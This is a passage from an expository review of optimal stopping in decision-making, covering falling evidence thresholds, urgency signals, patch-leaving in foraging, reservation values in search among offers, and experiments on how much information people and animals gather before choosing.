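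Usually the agent doesn't know how good its evidence is. For example, the bird may not be able to tell whether there is mist over the clearing, and may consider mist and clear air equally likely. Its looks are right 80% of the time in clear air but only 50% of the time in mist. After three good looks in a row, the probability that the hedge is full is 83%. After eight good looks and five bad ones, good looks still outnumber bad ones by three, but the probability is only 59%, because such mixed results are more likely in mist.

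The next look also becomes less useful. After one good look and one bad one, the chance of clear air is 39%, and a third look would raise the bird's chance of choosing correctly by about 12 percentage points. After six of each, the chance of clear air is 6%, and a thirteenth look would add about 2 points. The bird might therefore reasonably take a third look but guess instead of taking a thirteenth.

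Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making*, worked out the best policy for the dot task when difficulty varies unpredictably between trials. If the strength of the motion follows a normal distribution with variance v around zero, and the noise has unit variance, then after time t the viewer's confidence that the motion is to the right is

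Φ( x ÷ √(t + 1/v) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The longer the viewer has watched, the less confidence a given total x supports. Drugowitsch and colleagues then used backward induction to find the level of confidence at which the viewer should answer. This level falls towards one half over time, even if every second costs the same. It falls faster if the trials are hard on the whole, if the next trial comes soon, or if each second costs more than the last. The same falling threshold applies to easy and hard trials, because the viewer doesn't know in advance which kind it faces. *Time-varying decision boundaries* likewise derives best policies whose thresholds may or may not change with time, depending on the mix of difficulties and the delays between trials.

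Someone who always waits for the same total of accumulated evidence before deciding accepts less and less confidence as time passes, as Tajima, Drugowitsch and Pouget (2016) point out in *Optimal policy for value-based decision-making*. Most experiments on the shape of the threshold measure accumulated evidence, so finding a constant threshold in a task of mixed difficulty does not show that people require constant confidence.

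### Choosing between things of unknown value

In the dot task, a correct answer earns the same reward whether the trial is hard or easy. When a diner chooses between two lunches, the choice is hard mostly when the lunches are about equally good, so it hardly matters which one the diner picks. Bhui (2019) observes in *Testing Optimal Timing in Value-Linked Decision Making* that in choices like this, taking a long time to decide suggests both that the problem is hard and that the options are similar in value.

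While the options remain tied, the expected value of perfect information falls as the diner thinks, but stays the same for the viewer of dots. If the diner's uncertainty about the difference in value between the two lunches is normally distributed, learning the truth is worth about 0.4 times the standard deviation. At first that standard deviation might be 2, so the truth is worth 0.80. If further thought cuts it to 0.5 and the lunches are still tied, the truth is worth only 0.20. For a viewer at even odds, the truth is always worth half a reward, however long the trial has lasted. The viewer should give up because the truth is becoming harder to get, while the diner should give up partly because learning it would now bring little benefit.

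Tajima and colleagues derived the best policy for such choices, assuming that values are normally distributed and that evidence about both options arrives at the same time. The agent needs to track only the difference between its two estimates, and the threshold on that difference falls with time. If the agent has a long series of choices to make in a limited period, it also gives up the average reward it could be earning during each second of thought, so the threshold falls faster. It falls faster still when the options tend to be good, since there is more to gain by moving on.

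The result depends on some of the assumptions. The simple difference rule fails if utility doesn't rise in proportion to reward, and a standard diffusion model can't carry out the best policy for some kinds of correlation between the options. *Magnitude-sensitive reaction times reveal non-linear time costs in multi-alternative decision-making* explains that if waiting shrinks a reward by a constant proportion, instead of subtracting a constant amount, the best policy for two options can depend on how good both are as well as on the difference between them.

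Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, studied an agent who is uncertain about the utility of each option and loses a constant amount of utility per unit of time spent deciding. They proved that this agent's quick choices are more likely to be correct than its slow ones, provided its prior beliefs are correct. In the classical model, the agent knows how much the options differ in utility but not which is better, and its slow choices are as accurate as its quick ones. Fudenberg and colleagues report that their result fits the observed relation between decision time and choice better than the classical model does. But errors can be slower than correct choices for other reasons, such as drift that varies from trial to trial, so slow errors are weak evidence that people's thresholds fall.

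### Whether real thresholds fall

Drugowitsch and colleagues tested their model on two monkeys, with 2,615 and 3,534 trials, and six practised people, with about 560 trials each. They used six strengths of motion, with between 0% and 51.2% of the dots moving together. A model whose threshold could change almost freely over time fitted the data from all eight subjects better than a model with a constant threshold, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. For a given strength of motion, the monkeys' accuracy rose briefly and then fell as they took longer to decide, whereas a constant threshold predicts no change.

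This comparison was not very demanding. The constant model had only three parameters, and it scored very badly for some subjects because it gave a few trials a probability close to zero. Drugowitsch and colleagues also calculated the cost per second of watching that would make the subjects' behaviour optimal. They concluded that this cost is roughly steady at first and then rises, after about 400 milliseconds in one monkey and 650 in the other. The calculation assumes that the subjects stopped optimally, so it isn't evidence that they did.

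A broader comparison favoured constant thresholds. *Revisiting the evidence for collapsing boundaries and urgency signals in perceptual decision-making* (Hawkins and colleagues, 2015) analysed nine data sets from people and monkeys in three kinds of task. Bornstein and Shvartsman report that when both models allowed variation between trials, constant thresholds fitted most of the people better and falling thresholds fitted most of the monkeys better. They add that when the falling-threshold model did not allow this variation, constant thresholds fitted a smaller majority of the people better, and the monkeys were evenly split between the two models.

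Practice may explain the difference, since the monkeys had far more of it. This analysis again favoured falling thresholds for the six practised people whom Drugowitsch and colleagues studied. When Hawkins and colleagues repeated that experiment without the extensive training, constant thresholds fitted better. This makes sense if people have to learn from experience how a task's evidence and rewards behave before they can adjust to them.

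Bornstein and Shvartsman object that the comparison used one convenient family of curves for the falling threshold instead of the optimal curve for each task. They add that the penalty for extra parameters may have favoured constant thresholds, and that the tasks were not chosen to be ones where a falling threshold helps. A similar penalty may have influenced the results of *Comparing fixed and collapsing boundary versions of the diffusion model* (2016), in which constant thresholds did better in all six experiments, four on judging numbers of items and two on motion.

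Other tasks have given the opposite result. In *Some task demands induce collapsing bounds*, the same people could answer whenever they liked on some trials, but on others the experimenters demanded an answer at a set moment. The data strongly favoured falling thresholds. A person who may have to answer at any moment has a reason to settle for less evidence, though the study can't show whether people would do so without those demands.

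*Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making* (Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2025) reports the most direct recent test, which made slow decisions less rewarding. Four people each completed 40 sessions of the dot task, with about 234 trials per session. They gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for an error, and tried to earn points as fast as they could. After ten sessions of stable performance, the experimenters began cancelling trials that ran past a deadline, without telling the participants. They set the deadlines to catch about 10% of trials if nobody changed their behaviour, and made each cancellation look as though the participant's eyes had strayed.

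Participants became faster and less accurate after the cost of time changed. Kira and colleagues estimated the thresholds without assuming any particular shape, by finding the level at each moment that would produce the observed share of decisions. The thresholds already fell with time before the change, and they fell more steeply afterwards. Performance came close to the best possible, although the shape of the threshold differed from person to person. Because the same people worked under two costs of time, this is better evidence than a good fit in a single condition. But there were only four participants, all highly practised, and the method attributes to the threshold any feature of the timing that the rest of the model doesn't explain.

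*Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of models of how people decide when to go, reports mixed support for falling thresholds even in traffic, where the chance to act does pass. Two of the studies it covers estimated the threshold separately for different gaps in traffic. People required the least evidence when the approaching vehicle was an intermediate time away, and more when it was nearer or farther. A threshold that simply falls as the vehicle approaches would not produce this pattern. *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules* points out that such models need many trials to estimate their parameters, so they mostly describe a person's average rule, which may differ from the rule the person follows on any one trial.

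### Falling thresholds and rising urgency

A person could also come to need less evidence without lowering any threshold. In urgency models, a signal that grows with time pushes the person toward a decision regardless of the evidence. Suppose the person acts when the running total of evidence, x, plus an urgency signal, u(t), reaches a constant level L. This is the same as acting when x reaches L − u(t), which is a falling threshold. If the signal multiplies the total instead, the person acts when x reaches L ÷ u(t), which also falls. As long as the signal adds no noise and changes nothing else, urgency models and falling-threshold models predict the same choices at the same times, so data on choices and reaction times cannot separate them. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* treats them as equivalent.

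Some urgency models differ in their predictions. *The computations that support simple decision-making* (Evans, Hawkins and colleagues, 2017) describes the urgency-gating model as one in which the decision depends only on the most recent evidence. In another version, urgency amplifies each new piece of evidence before the agent adds it to the total. An experimenter could distinguish these models from a plain falling threshold by inserting a short burst of extra motion early or late in a trial, then requiring an answer at a set time. With a falling threshold, the two bursts should count equally on trials where the viewer has not yet decided. If urgency amplifies new evidence, the late burst should count more. If only recent evidence matters, the early burst should have little effect by the end.

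Brain recordings can distinguish a falling threshold from rising urgency even when behaviour cannot. If the threshold falls, the activity that represents the evidence should be lower at the moment of commitment in late decisions than in early ones. If urgency rises, activity for both options should increase together, and the level at commitment should stay the same. *A neural mechanism of speed-accuracy tradeoff in macaque area LIP* reports the second pattern when monkeys switched between speed and accuracy. But the mechanism doesn't matter for judging whether people and animals stop at the right time if both mechanisms lead them to act at the same moment.

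### Too long on close choices

In *Irrational time allocation in decision-making*, Oud and colleagues (2016) found that people spent too much time on problems where the options were close, even though they had incentives to spend it on problems where one option was much better. All the models of value-based choice above imply that people should instead give up fairly soon when two options seem about equal. When the experimenters cut people off for taking too long over a decision, they used their time better.

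A constant threshold would make people spend too long choosing between similar options, because the accumulated evidence takes longest to reach the threshold when it favours neither option. Tajima and colleagues suggest that the participants may instead have expected the options to differ more than they did, and so kept looking for a difference. A cut-off would help in either case, so its benefit doesn't show which explanation is right.

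Tajima and colleagues also warn against treating every slow choice as a mistake. In many experiments, people make a set number of choices with no time limit and receive one of the items they chose. Hurrying gains them only an earlier end to the session, so a long hesitation between two good snacks may be reasonable. This reasoning doesn't apply to the experiment by Oud and colleagues, where time spent on one choice left less time for others.

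## The cost of time in foraging and in search among offers

A bird that stays a minute longer at one bush gets to every later bush a minute later. Over a long day of feeding at many bushes, the opportunity cost of that minute equals the bird's average intake per minute, including time in flight. The biologist Eric Charnov used this idea in 1976 to derive a stopping rule called the marginal value theorem. Under this rule, a forager should leave a patch when its intake rate there falls to its average rate across the whole environment.

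### When to leave a patch

Suppose that all bushes are alike, that a bush has yielded G(t) units of food in total after t minutes, and that the flight to the next bush takes τ minutes. If the bird always stays for t minutes, its long-run rate of intake is

R(t) = G(t) ÷ (t + τ)

This rate is highest where its derivative is zero, which gives

G′(t) = G(t) ÷ (t + τ)

The left side is what the bush yields per minute at the moment of leaving, and the right side is the average rate. Staying raises the average as long as the bush yields more than the average, and lowers it once the bush yields less.

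For example, suppose each bush holds 10 units of food and the bird has eaten 10(1 − e^(−t/5)) of them after t minutes there. It eats 2 units per minute at first, and the rate falls as the remaining berries become harder to find.

| Minutes at each bush | Yield per minute on leaving | Average per minute, 5-minute flights | Average per minute, 10-minute flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
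| 4 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 5.73 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| 7.53 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| 12 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The best stay is about 5.7 minutes if flights take 5 minutes, and about 7.5 minutes if they take 10. Longer flights lower the rate at which the bird can get food elsewhere, so it should stay until the bush is more depleted. If some bushes are fuller than others, the bird should leave each one when its yield drops to the same rate, which means staying longer at the fuller ones.

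The bird needs the average rate to choose how long to stay, but the average rate depends on how long it stays. Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026), in *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, solve this by guessing a rate, working out the best stays for it, calculating the rate those stays would give, and using that as the next guess until the guessed and calculated rates agree. In the example with 5-minute flights, a guess of 0.5 leads to stays of 6.9 minutes, which give a rate of 0.63. A guess of 0.63 then leads to stays of 5.8 minutes, which give a rate of 0.636, the maximum to three decimal places.

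An animal could do something similar by keeping a running average of what it has earned and leaving a patch when it yields less than that. But to learn the average, the animal has to travel more to sample more patches, loses feeding time on the way, and risks leaving a good patch too soon (Eliassen, 2009). People may also have alternatives at several levels. *Performance-gated deliberation* notes that a person can move on from a job or from a whole career, and that the value of each alternative can change.

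### What people and animals do

Constantino and Daw (2015), in *Learning the opportunity cost of time in a patch-foraging task*, asked people to choose repeatedly between harvesting a depleting resource and switching to a fresh one. The average rate of reward differed between blocks of the experiment, and people adjusted their choices to it. A rule that compares the next harvest with a running average of past rewards predicted individual decisions better than temporal-difference learning, the main theory in neuroscience of how people learn the value of their actions step by step from errors in their predictions.

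*Chronic and Acute Stress Promote Overexploitation in Serial Decision Making* (Lenow, Constantino and colleagues, 2017) used a very similar task, in which 65 people picked apples in virtual orchards. The first harvest from a tree yielded about 10 apples. Each further harvest took 3 seconds and yielded, on average, 88% of the one before. The next tree was 6 seconds away in some orchards and 12 seconds away in others. If every tree were average, the best policy would be to harvest each tree four times in the 6-second orchards and six times in the 12-second orchards.

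People tended to stay longer than was optimal if the experiment raised their cortisol (a stress hormone) more, or if they reported more stress over the past month. Lenow and colleagues suggest that stress makes the environment seem poorer, so people would think they lose less by staying. They did not manipulate long-term stress, so something else may explain its link with staying longer.

Scholey and colleagues reanalysed data from two computer games, with 39 and 29 people, and from an experiment in which eight rats pressed a lever for shrinking amounts of sugar water. As the theorem predicts, foragers in all three data sets stayed longer in richer patches, and longer in any given patch when the environment was poorer. *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification* cites evidence that monkeys, seals and even plants also behave as the theorem predicts.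 Although the people and rats adjusted their stays in the right direction, they stayed too long in all three data sets.

### Why foragers stay too long

Some explanations treat overstaying as a bias. A forager might discount delayed rewards, dislike the risk of an unknown patch, or be reluctant to give up on a patch after spending time there.

Another possibility is that foragers can't time their departures precisely. In the data Scholey and colleagues studied, the same forager left at different times under the same conditions, with a standard deviation of about 20% to 50% of its average stay. This gives it a reason to aim late. In the example with 5-minute flights, always leaving three minutes too early would lower the bird's rate of intake by 14%, compared with 5% for always leaving three minutes too late. If the bird always misses its intended time by three minutes, early as often as late,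 it should aim to stay about 7.0 minutes instead of 5.7.

Scholey and colleagues explain overstaying differently. In their model, a forager becomes more likely to leave as the patch's yield falls, and the average rate of the environment determines how much weight the yield gets. A forager that gives the yield too much weight will overstay even if it knows all the rates exactly. The model reproduces both the average leaving times and their spread. But Scholey and colleagues estimate the weight from the same behaviour, so the model doesn't explain why the weight would be too high.

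Foragers may also stay too long because they are still learning about their environment. Simonelli, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Human foraging strategies flexibly adapt to resource distribution and time constraints*, had 34 people steer an astronaut between four areas in a video game and open boxes of coins. As the 40 trials went on, people opened fewer boxes in the first area before leaving it, visited more areas and collected more coins. They also got faster at moving around, which changes the best time to leave, so by leaving earlier they weren't necessarily just correcting a mistake. In *BitterBuster*, another study of foraging in a virtual world, people's average reward rate rose from 0.078 to 0.117 over three rounds.

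Inexperience is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the data that Scholey and colleagues studied, leaving times varied about as much late in the session as early on, although experience should have reduced uncertainty. *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils* reports that people overstayed and gerbils did not, even though the experimenters had told the people that trying to find every reward would hurt their overall performance.

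Sometimes a long stay is the result of good planning. Foragers can often choose which patch to visit next, although the marginal value theorem assumes they can't. In *Model-based planning in structured foraging environments*, Zalabak, Bustamante and Kool (2026) analysed data from 127 people who spent 30 minutes collecting coins on three islands. Each harvest took 3 seconds and yielded, on average, 88% as much as the one before, and each journey took 10 seconds. The first harvest on an island was worth between 5 and 25 coins, and this value drifted separately for each island. To leave, people chose between two boats, each of which went to its usual island 80% of the time and to the other one 20% of the time.

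People left sooner when the average rate was high and stayed longer when they expected more from the next harvest, as the theorem predicts. They also left sooner when the other two islands had recently been rich, and this effect was stronger in people whose choice of boat showed more planning. If a boat had gone off course and reached a rich island, someone who planned would later try to return by taking the boat that usually went there, while someone acting from habit would take the boat that had brought the reward. A second group of participants showed the same pattern, although the link with planning was modest.

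Zalabak and colleagues then simulated agents that gave different weights to the other islands. Agents whose choices were fairly consistent did best when they gave about 30% of the weight to the other islands and 70% to the overall average. The overall average includes the rewards of the island the agent is leaving, which it can't return to straight away, so it is a poor estimate of the rewards that come next. When the other islands are poor, the agent should stay longer than it would if it used only the overall average. This could explain some apparent overstaying, but not a general tendency, because by the same reasoning the agent should leave earlier when the other islands are rich.

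### When the average rate is the wrong price

The marginal value theorem also assumes that foraging goes on indefinitely. Suppose instead that night is coming and the bird has just reached a fresh bush, with the next one 5 minutes away. If 12 minutes of daylight are left, the bird should leave after 3.5 minutes and spend the last 3.5 minutes at the second bush. This brings it 10.1 units of food, compared with 9.1 if it stays. If only 10 minutes are left, it should stay until dark and get 8.6 units, because dividing its time between two bushes would bring only 7.9.

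The bird should value a minute at the amount of food one more minute of daylight would add, which is 0.99 units in the first case and 0.27 in the second. If it used the long-run average of 0.64 instead, it would stay too long at the first bush in the first case and leave when it should stay in the second. A chess player with a fixed amount of time on the clock faces a similar problem.

Simonelli and colleagues gave people 50 seconds of foraging time on some trials and 25 on others. The boxes in a rich area held 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 coins, in the order people opened them, and those in a poor area held 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Reaching another box took 3.4 seconds on average in the same area and 6.1 seconds in a different one. Because of the deadline, they could not use the marginal value theorem to find the best strategy, so they worked backwards through a tree of possible choices, the method used earlier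 to find the bird's best sequence of looks.

According to the theorem, the length of the session should not affect when a forager leaves an area, but in this game it did. When two areas were rich and two were poor, people opened about 0.6 more boxes in the first area if they had the longer session. The clock stopped whenever the astronaut stood in the central zone between the areas, so people could think there without using up session time.

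The average rate is also the wrong measure of the value of time for someone who wants only one thing. A person looking for a flat stops searching after taking one, so the value of another week of searching depends on how much better the next flats might be than the best one available now.

### Accepting an offer

Suppose a person can draw offers one at a time, pays c for each draw, and will keep only one offer. The offers are independent, they come from a known distribution, and there is no limit on how many the person can draw. Let z be the value of continuing to search in the best possible way. After turning down an offer, the person faces the same problem as before, so z stays the same and

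z = −c + E[max(x, z)]

where x is the next offer and E means the average over possible offers. Subtracting z from both sides and rearranging gives

E[max(x − z, 0)] = c

This z is the reservation value, and the person should accept the first offer above it. The average amount by which the next offer would exceed z, counting the excess as zero for lower offers, equals the cost of a draw.

If offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, this average excess is (100 − z)² ÷ 200. With a cost of 2 per draw, z is 80. One offer in five is above 80, so the search takes five draws on average and costs 10. The accepted offer averages 90, which leaves 80 after costs, the same as z. Someone who had to fix the number of draws in advance would do best with six, averaging 73.7 after costs.

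A myopic rule gives the right answer in this problem, although it made the bird stop looking at the hedge too soon. If one more draw isn't worth making, a longer series of draws isn't either, because each later draw would have to beat an offer at least as good as the current one.

### Satisficing

Herbert Simon argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that people often lack the information and computing power to find the best option. They may instead take the first option that meets some standard, which Simon called an aspiration level. This later became known as satisficing. In the search problem above, satisficing with a standard of 80 is the optimal policy, even though people often contrast satisficing with optimizing.

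The standard doesn't have to be exact. A person who accepts the first offer above 70 averages 78.3 after costs, compared with 75 for a standard of 90 and 71 for a standard of 50. Simon suggested that the aspiration level rises when people easily find satisfactory options and falls when they don't. He did not derive it from an optimal policy.

Seeing someone take the first acceptable option therefore doesn't show whether they are searching optimally. Measuring how their standard changes with the cost of searching would be more informative. If each draw cost 8 instead of 2, for example, the best standard would fall from 80 to 60.

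### Limited draws, lost offers and unknown odds

If the number of draws is limited but the person can go back to earlier offers, the standard should stay at 80. They should stop at the first offer above it or, if the draws run out, take the best offer so far. If there is no limit, being able to go back makes no difference, because the person would never want to return to an offer they had rejected.

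The standard should fall only if the draws are limited and rejected offers are lost. With three draws left, at a cost of 2 each, the person should accept anything above 65.7. The standard falls to 59.5 with two draws left and to 48 with one left. These values come from working backwards from the last draw, when the person has to accept whatever is offered.

When the person doesn't know the distribution, they also learn from each offer about the offers to come, so a single standard can't always produce the best choices. Suppose that in a poor market every job pays 40, while in a good market half the jobs pay 60 and half pay 90. A job seeker who doesn't know which market they are in, and pays 2 for each further offer, should accept an offer of 40, because it means that no job pays more. But they should reject an offer of 60, because the next offer then has an even chance of being 90.

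### Options that differ in cost and spread

Sometimes a searcher knows in advance that the options differ, and has to choose which to investigate first as well as when to stop. The economist Martin Weitzman solved a version of this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). Each option is a closed box with its own opening cost cᵢ and its own known distribution of prizes xᵢ. The searcher can open any number of boxes but keeps only one prize. The reservation value of each box is the zᵢ at which

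E[max(xᵢ − zᵢ, 0)] = cᵢ

Weitzman's rule is to open the boxes in order of reservation value, highest first, and to stop when the best prize so far is at least as large as the reservation value of every closed box.

Suppose box A is sure to hold 60 and costs 10 to open, while box B costs 2 to open and holds 100 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. A's reservation value is 50, and B's is 90 because 0.2 × (100 − 90) = 2. The searcher should therefore open B first, although its average prize is only 20, and open A if B is empty. This yields 58 on average after costs, compared with 56 for opening A and then B, and 50 for opening only A. A wide spread of possible prizes makes a box more attractive because the searcher can ignore a bad result but keep a good one.

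Weitzman's rule applies only when the prizes are independent, the searcher can return to any box it has opened, and it must open a box before taking the prize. The bird at its bush could fly to the hedge without looking at it first, so the rule doesn't cover its choice.

### How people search with limited chances

Baumann, Singmann and colleagues (2020), in *A linear threshold model for optimal stopping behavior*, studied people buying tickets. Each sequence had ten prices, shown one at a time, and people couldn't go back to a ticket they had passed over. The best policy is to become less demanding as the remaining chances run out, slowly at first and then faster. In the example with offers between 0 and 100, the standard falls by 6.2 when the number of remaining draws goes from three to two, and by 11.5 when it goes from two to one. People's choices fitted a simpler pattern, in which the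 standard changes by the same amount at every step. This model explained the choices better than earlier models did and also predicted how people would search when the distribution of prices changed.

A straight line is easier to follow than the optimal curve, and it keeps the main feature of the best policy, settling for less as time runs out. But it can't match the curve throughout, so a person who follows it will be too demanding at some points in the sequence or too easily satisfied at others.

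The value of searching further also depends on what the searcher will do later. Kolling, Scholl and colleagues (2018), in *Prospection, Perseverance, and Insight in Sequential Behavior*, found that people considered both the situations they might meet and how they were likely to respond. They avoided situations in which they would be prone to biases, such as failing to adjust when the prospects changed. Someone who expects to hold out too long for a better offer may therefore be right to accept one that a perfect searcher would refuse.

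## How much evidence people gather, and which evidence

The ticket buyers in the last section could accept any price they saw. In many other experiments, observations only provide information, and people decide how many to gather before making a single choice. Since the 1960s, psychologists have compared the number people gather with the optimal number. People gather too many in some tasks and too few in others.

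### Too much or too little

In 1966 Amos Tversky and Ward Edwards published an experiment in which people faced two lights for 1,000 trials. One light came on in 60% or 70% of trials, depending on the group. On each trial people could bet on a light, gaining 5 cents if right and losing 5 cents if wrong, or give up the bet and watch which light came on. Watching was the only way to learn, because the experimenters did not show people how their bets turned out.

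In the 70% group, a bet on the better light was worth 2 cents on average, so someone who knew which light was better would give up that much by watching instead of betting. Someone who knew the percentage, but not which light it applied to, should have watched until one light had come on eight more times than the other, which takes about 20 trials, and then bet on that light for all the remaining trials. People watched on far more trials than that. They may have suspected that the odds would change, which would be a good reason to keep checking.

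People may also infer too little from the evidence they see. In another of Edwards's tasks, one bag holds 70% red poker chips and 30% blue, a second bag holds the reverse, and someone draws chips from one of them. After eight red chips and four blue, the chance that they come from the mostly red bag is 97%, but people typically put it at 70% to 80%. People who underestimate evidence in this way will want more of it before acting.

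Wickens, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Paying a price for information*, describe an "information purchase bias", in which people buy information that costs more than it can be expected to earn them. They studied it with a search for a downed aircraft, in which people could pay extra for a more powerful sensor. But in three experiments reported in *Predecisional information acquisition* (1987), people persistently bought less information than was optimal, and also bought from poor sources when better ones were available.

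A much larger study also found that people gathered too little evidence. In *Approach-Induced Biases in Human Information Sampling*, Hunt, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) analysed data from 32,445 players of a phone game. Each round has two rows of two face-down cards, numbered from 1 to 10, and in one version the player picks the row with the larger product. The player can turn over the first card for free, but gives up 10 points for the second, 15 for the third and 20 for the fourth. A correct choice wins 60 points and a wrong one loses 50.

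If the first card is a 2, the other row wins with probability 0.764, so guessing at once is worth 0.764 × 60 − 0.236 × 50, or about 34 points. If the next card on offer is in the same row, turning it over and then playing perfectly is worth only 28.8 points, so the player should guess. Hunt and colleagues calculated such values for every situation by working backwards through the game, and found that players generally turned over fewer cards than they should.

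This shortfall disappeared when the model subtracted an extra 5 points per card for the effort of turning it over. That may be a fair allowance for impatience in a phone game. But the researchers chose the penalty after seeing how people played, and some penalty will account for almost any shortfall, so the match is weak evidence that players were weighing that effort.

People may adjust how much they search in the right direction but not far enough, which would reconcile these results. They do gather more information when the stakes are higher and less when it costs more. But if they adjust too little, they will buy too much information when little is worth buying, as with the two lights, and too little when a lot is worth buying. The experiments differ in too many other ways to test this explanation.

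It is harder to judge whether people gather the right amount of evidence in the beads task, because the usual version has no penalty for drawing more beads. A person sees beads drawn one at a time from one of two jars, which might hold 85% pink and 15% green beads or the reverse, and says when they are ready to name the jar. Psychiatrists use the task because people with delusions tend to ask for fewer beads than other people do. Whether one bead is too few depends on how much the person minds waiting for another. A bead from these jars is as informative as a growl in the tiger game, so one bead makes a jar 85% likely, and a lead of two beads of one color makes it 97% likely. After the first bead, reaching that lead takes about 1.7 more beads on average, so it is worthwhile if the burden of each bead is less than about 7% of the difference in value between being right and being wrong. A person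 who finds the task tedious, or doesn't care about the answer, could reasonably stop at one.

### Small samples before one choice

Information is also free in studies of decisions from experience. People see two gambles whose possible outcomes they don't know, draw from either as often as they like without winning or losing anything, and then make one choice that counts. In a well-known experiment published by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues in 2004, people drew a median of only about 15 times across both gambles.

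In one choice used in this research, the first gamble pays $32 with a probability of 2.5% and the second pays $3 with a probability of 25%. Otherwise they pay nothing. The first is worth 80 cents on average and the second 75 cents. A person who draws seven times from the first has an 84% chance of never seeing the $32, and will probably prefer the second. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that people with limited attention often stop early and give too little weight to rare events.

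In 2010, Hertwig and Timothy Pleskac defended small samples, partly on the grounds that further draws add little. Suppose two gambles differ by $1 on average, and the outcomes of each are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $5. Five draws from each gamble identify the better one 62% of the time, ten draws 67% and twenty draws 74%. The first five draws from each gamble raise the average payoff by 12 cents compared with choosing at random, and the next five from each add only 5 cents.

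Small samples also exaggerate differences. After five draws from each of these gambles, the two sample averages are typically $2.65 apart, although the true difference is $1. After fifty draws from each, they are about $1.17 apart. The choice therefore looks easier to people who stop early.

But an easier choice is not necessarily a more accurate one. In this example, the worse gamble has the larger average after five draws 38% of the time. Exaggeration may explain why people feel ready to stop, but only the small gain from further draws could justify stopping. That gain is small here because the gambles are almost equally good and neither carries a small risk of a large loss. If one of them had a 2.5% chance of losing $1,000, most people who drew seven times would miss it, and a longer search would be worth far more than a few cents. The defence also doesn't explain which gamble people draw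 from next, or why they stop when they do.

### What people are trying to find out

Spektor and Wulff (2024), in *Predecisional information search adaptively reduces three types of uncertainty*, analyzed data from 55 studies, with over a million sampling decisions by more than 2,500 people. They distinguish structural uncertainty, about which outcomes a gamble can produce, from estimation uncertainty, about how much it pays on average, and computational uncertainty, about mistakes people might make in their calculations.

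People took 51.5% of draws from the gamble with the higher estimated average, barely more than chance. They took 58.6% from the gamble whose average was less certain, and 62.9% from the one that a rule favouring undiscovered outcomes would pick. At the individual level, 47.5% of people mostly looked for undiscovered outcomes, 14.7% mostly tried to improve their estimates, and about a third fitted none of the rules.

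People seemed to know when there was an outcome they had not yet seen. When they had seen both outcomes of one gamble but only one of the other's two, 73.5% of draws followed the discovery rule. Once they had seen all four outcomes, they switched to drawing from the gamble whose average was less certain. Experience with earlier problems partly explains why they looked for missing outcomes. After people first came across a fourth outcome, they searched more for missing ones, and the share of draws that fitted the discovery rule rose from 55% to 66%. They may also have reasoned that the experimenters would not have set such an easy choice, so there must be more to find.

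The search ended at the point of lowest combined uncertainty in 90.6% of cases. This test is easy to pass, because uncertainty usually falls with each draw and so tends to be lowest at the end, whatever the stopping rule. A more specific finding is that rare outcomes appeared unusually often near the end of a search, as they would if some people stopped once they had seen every outcome. Someone who drew from the $32 gamble until the prize appeared would, on average, see it in 9.5% of their draws instead of 2.5%. So stopping early can make a rare outcome look either too rare or too common, depending on whether it has appeared.

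Most people kept drawing after they had seen every possible outcome, and some apparently decided beforehand how many draws to take. Among searches of 11 draws or more, totals ending in zero were the most common, although they should have been the least common if people stopped at random. In 43.8% of those searches, people divided their draws equally between the two gambles. A total of 20, with ten from each, makes the averages easy to compare. A preference for round numbers makes sense if arithmetic takes effort and people can get it wrong, but no model that values only the information in a draw would predict it.

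### Where an ideal chooser would look

Someone choosing a snack from a shelf has to decide where to look next as well as when to stop. Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021), in *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, worked out an approximately optimal policy for this. In their model, looking at a snack brings to mind a series of noisy impressions of how good it would be. The chooser's estimate μ of its value has a precision λ, which is 1 divided by the variance. If impressions have a noise variance of σ², then after an impression x

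new λ = λ + 1/σ²

new μ = (λμ + x/σ²) ÷ (λ + 1/σ²)

The person updates their estimate only for the snack they are looking at. Each impression carries a penalty, and moving the eyes to another snack adds a further penalty. Once more looking is no longer worthwhile, the person takes the snack with the highest estimate.

An ideal chooser looks at the two leading options unless another is much more uncertain. Suppose three snacks have estimated values of 5, 4 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 2. Learning the exact value of the first snack would improve the choice by 0.40 on average, because it might turn out to be worth less than 4. Learning the second would help just as much, because it might be worth more than 5. Learning the third would improve the choice by only 0.02, but if its standard deviation were 5, the improvement would be 0.60. When there are only two options and both are equally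 uncertain, an ideal chooser has no reason to look at the favourite more than the other.

Callaway and colleagues tested the model on two experiments in which people rated 70 snacks and then made 100 choices among two or three of them while a camera tracked their eyes. They fitted the model to half of the trials and predicted the other half, using the same settings for both experiments. As predicted, people facing three snacks looked less and less at the worst one during a trial, and went back to the first snack sooner if they liked it. Their looks grew longer during a trial, except for the last one, which the choice cut short. But the model took longer than people did over hard choices among three snacks, and it chose between two snacks after looking at only one more often than people did.

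People also tend to choose the snack they have looked at longest. The model explains this partly by assuming that people initially underestimate how good the snacks are, so looking at one tends to raise their estimate of its value. *Optimal policy for attention-modulated decisions explains human fixation behavior* (2021) derives a similar policy for choosing between two snacks and reproduces many of the same patterns.

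In *Behavioral Signatures of Post-Decisional Attention in Preferential Choice*, Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026) found that two predictions of these models fail. If looking at a snack raises its estimated value, the last look should influence the choice more when both snacks are good, but it didn't. People who chose the snack they had rated lower should also have looked at it for an especially long time, since the extra looking would have to make up for the lower rating, but they didn't in the original experiment or in six other datasets.

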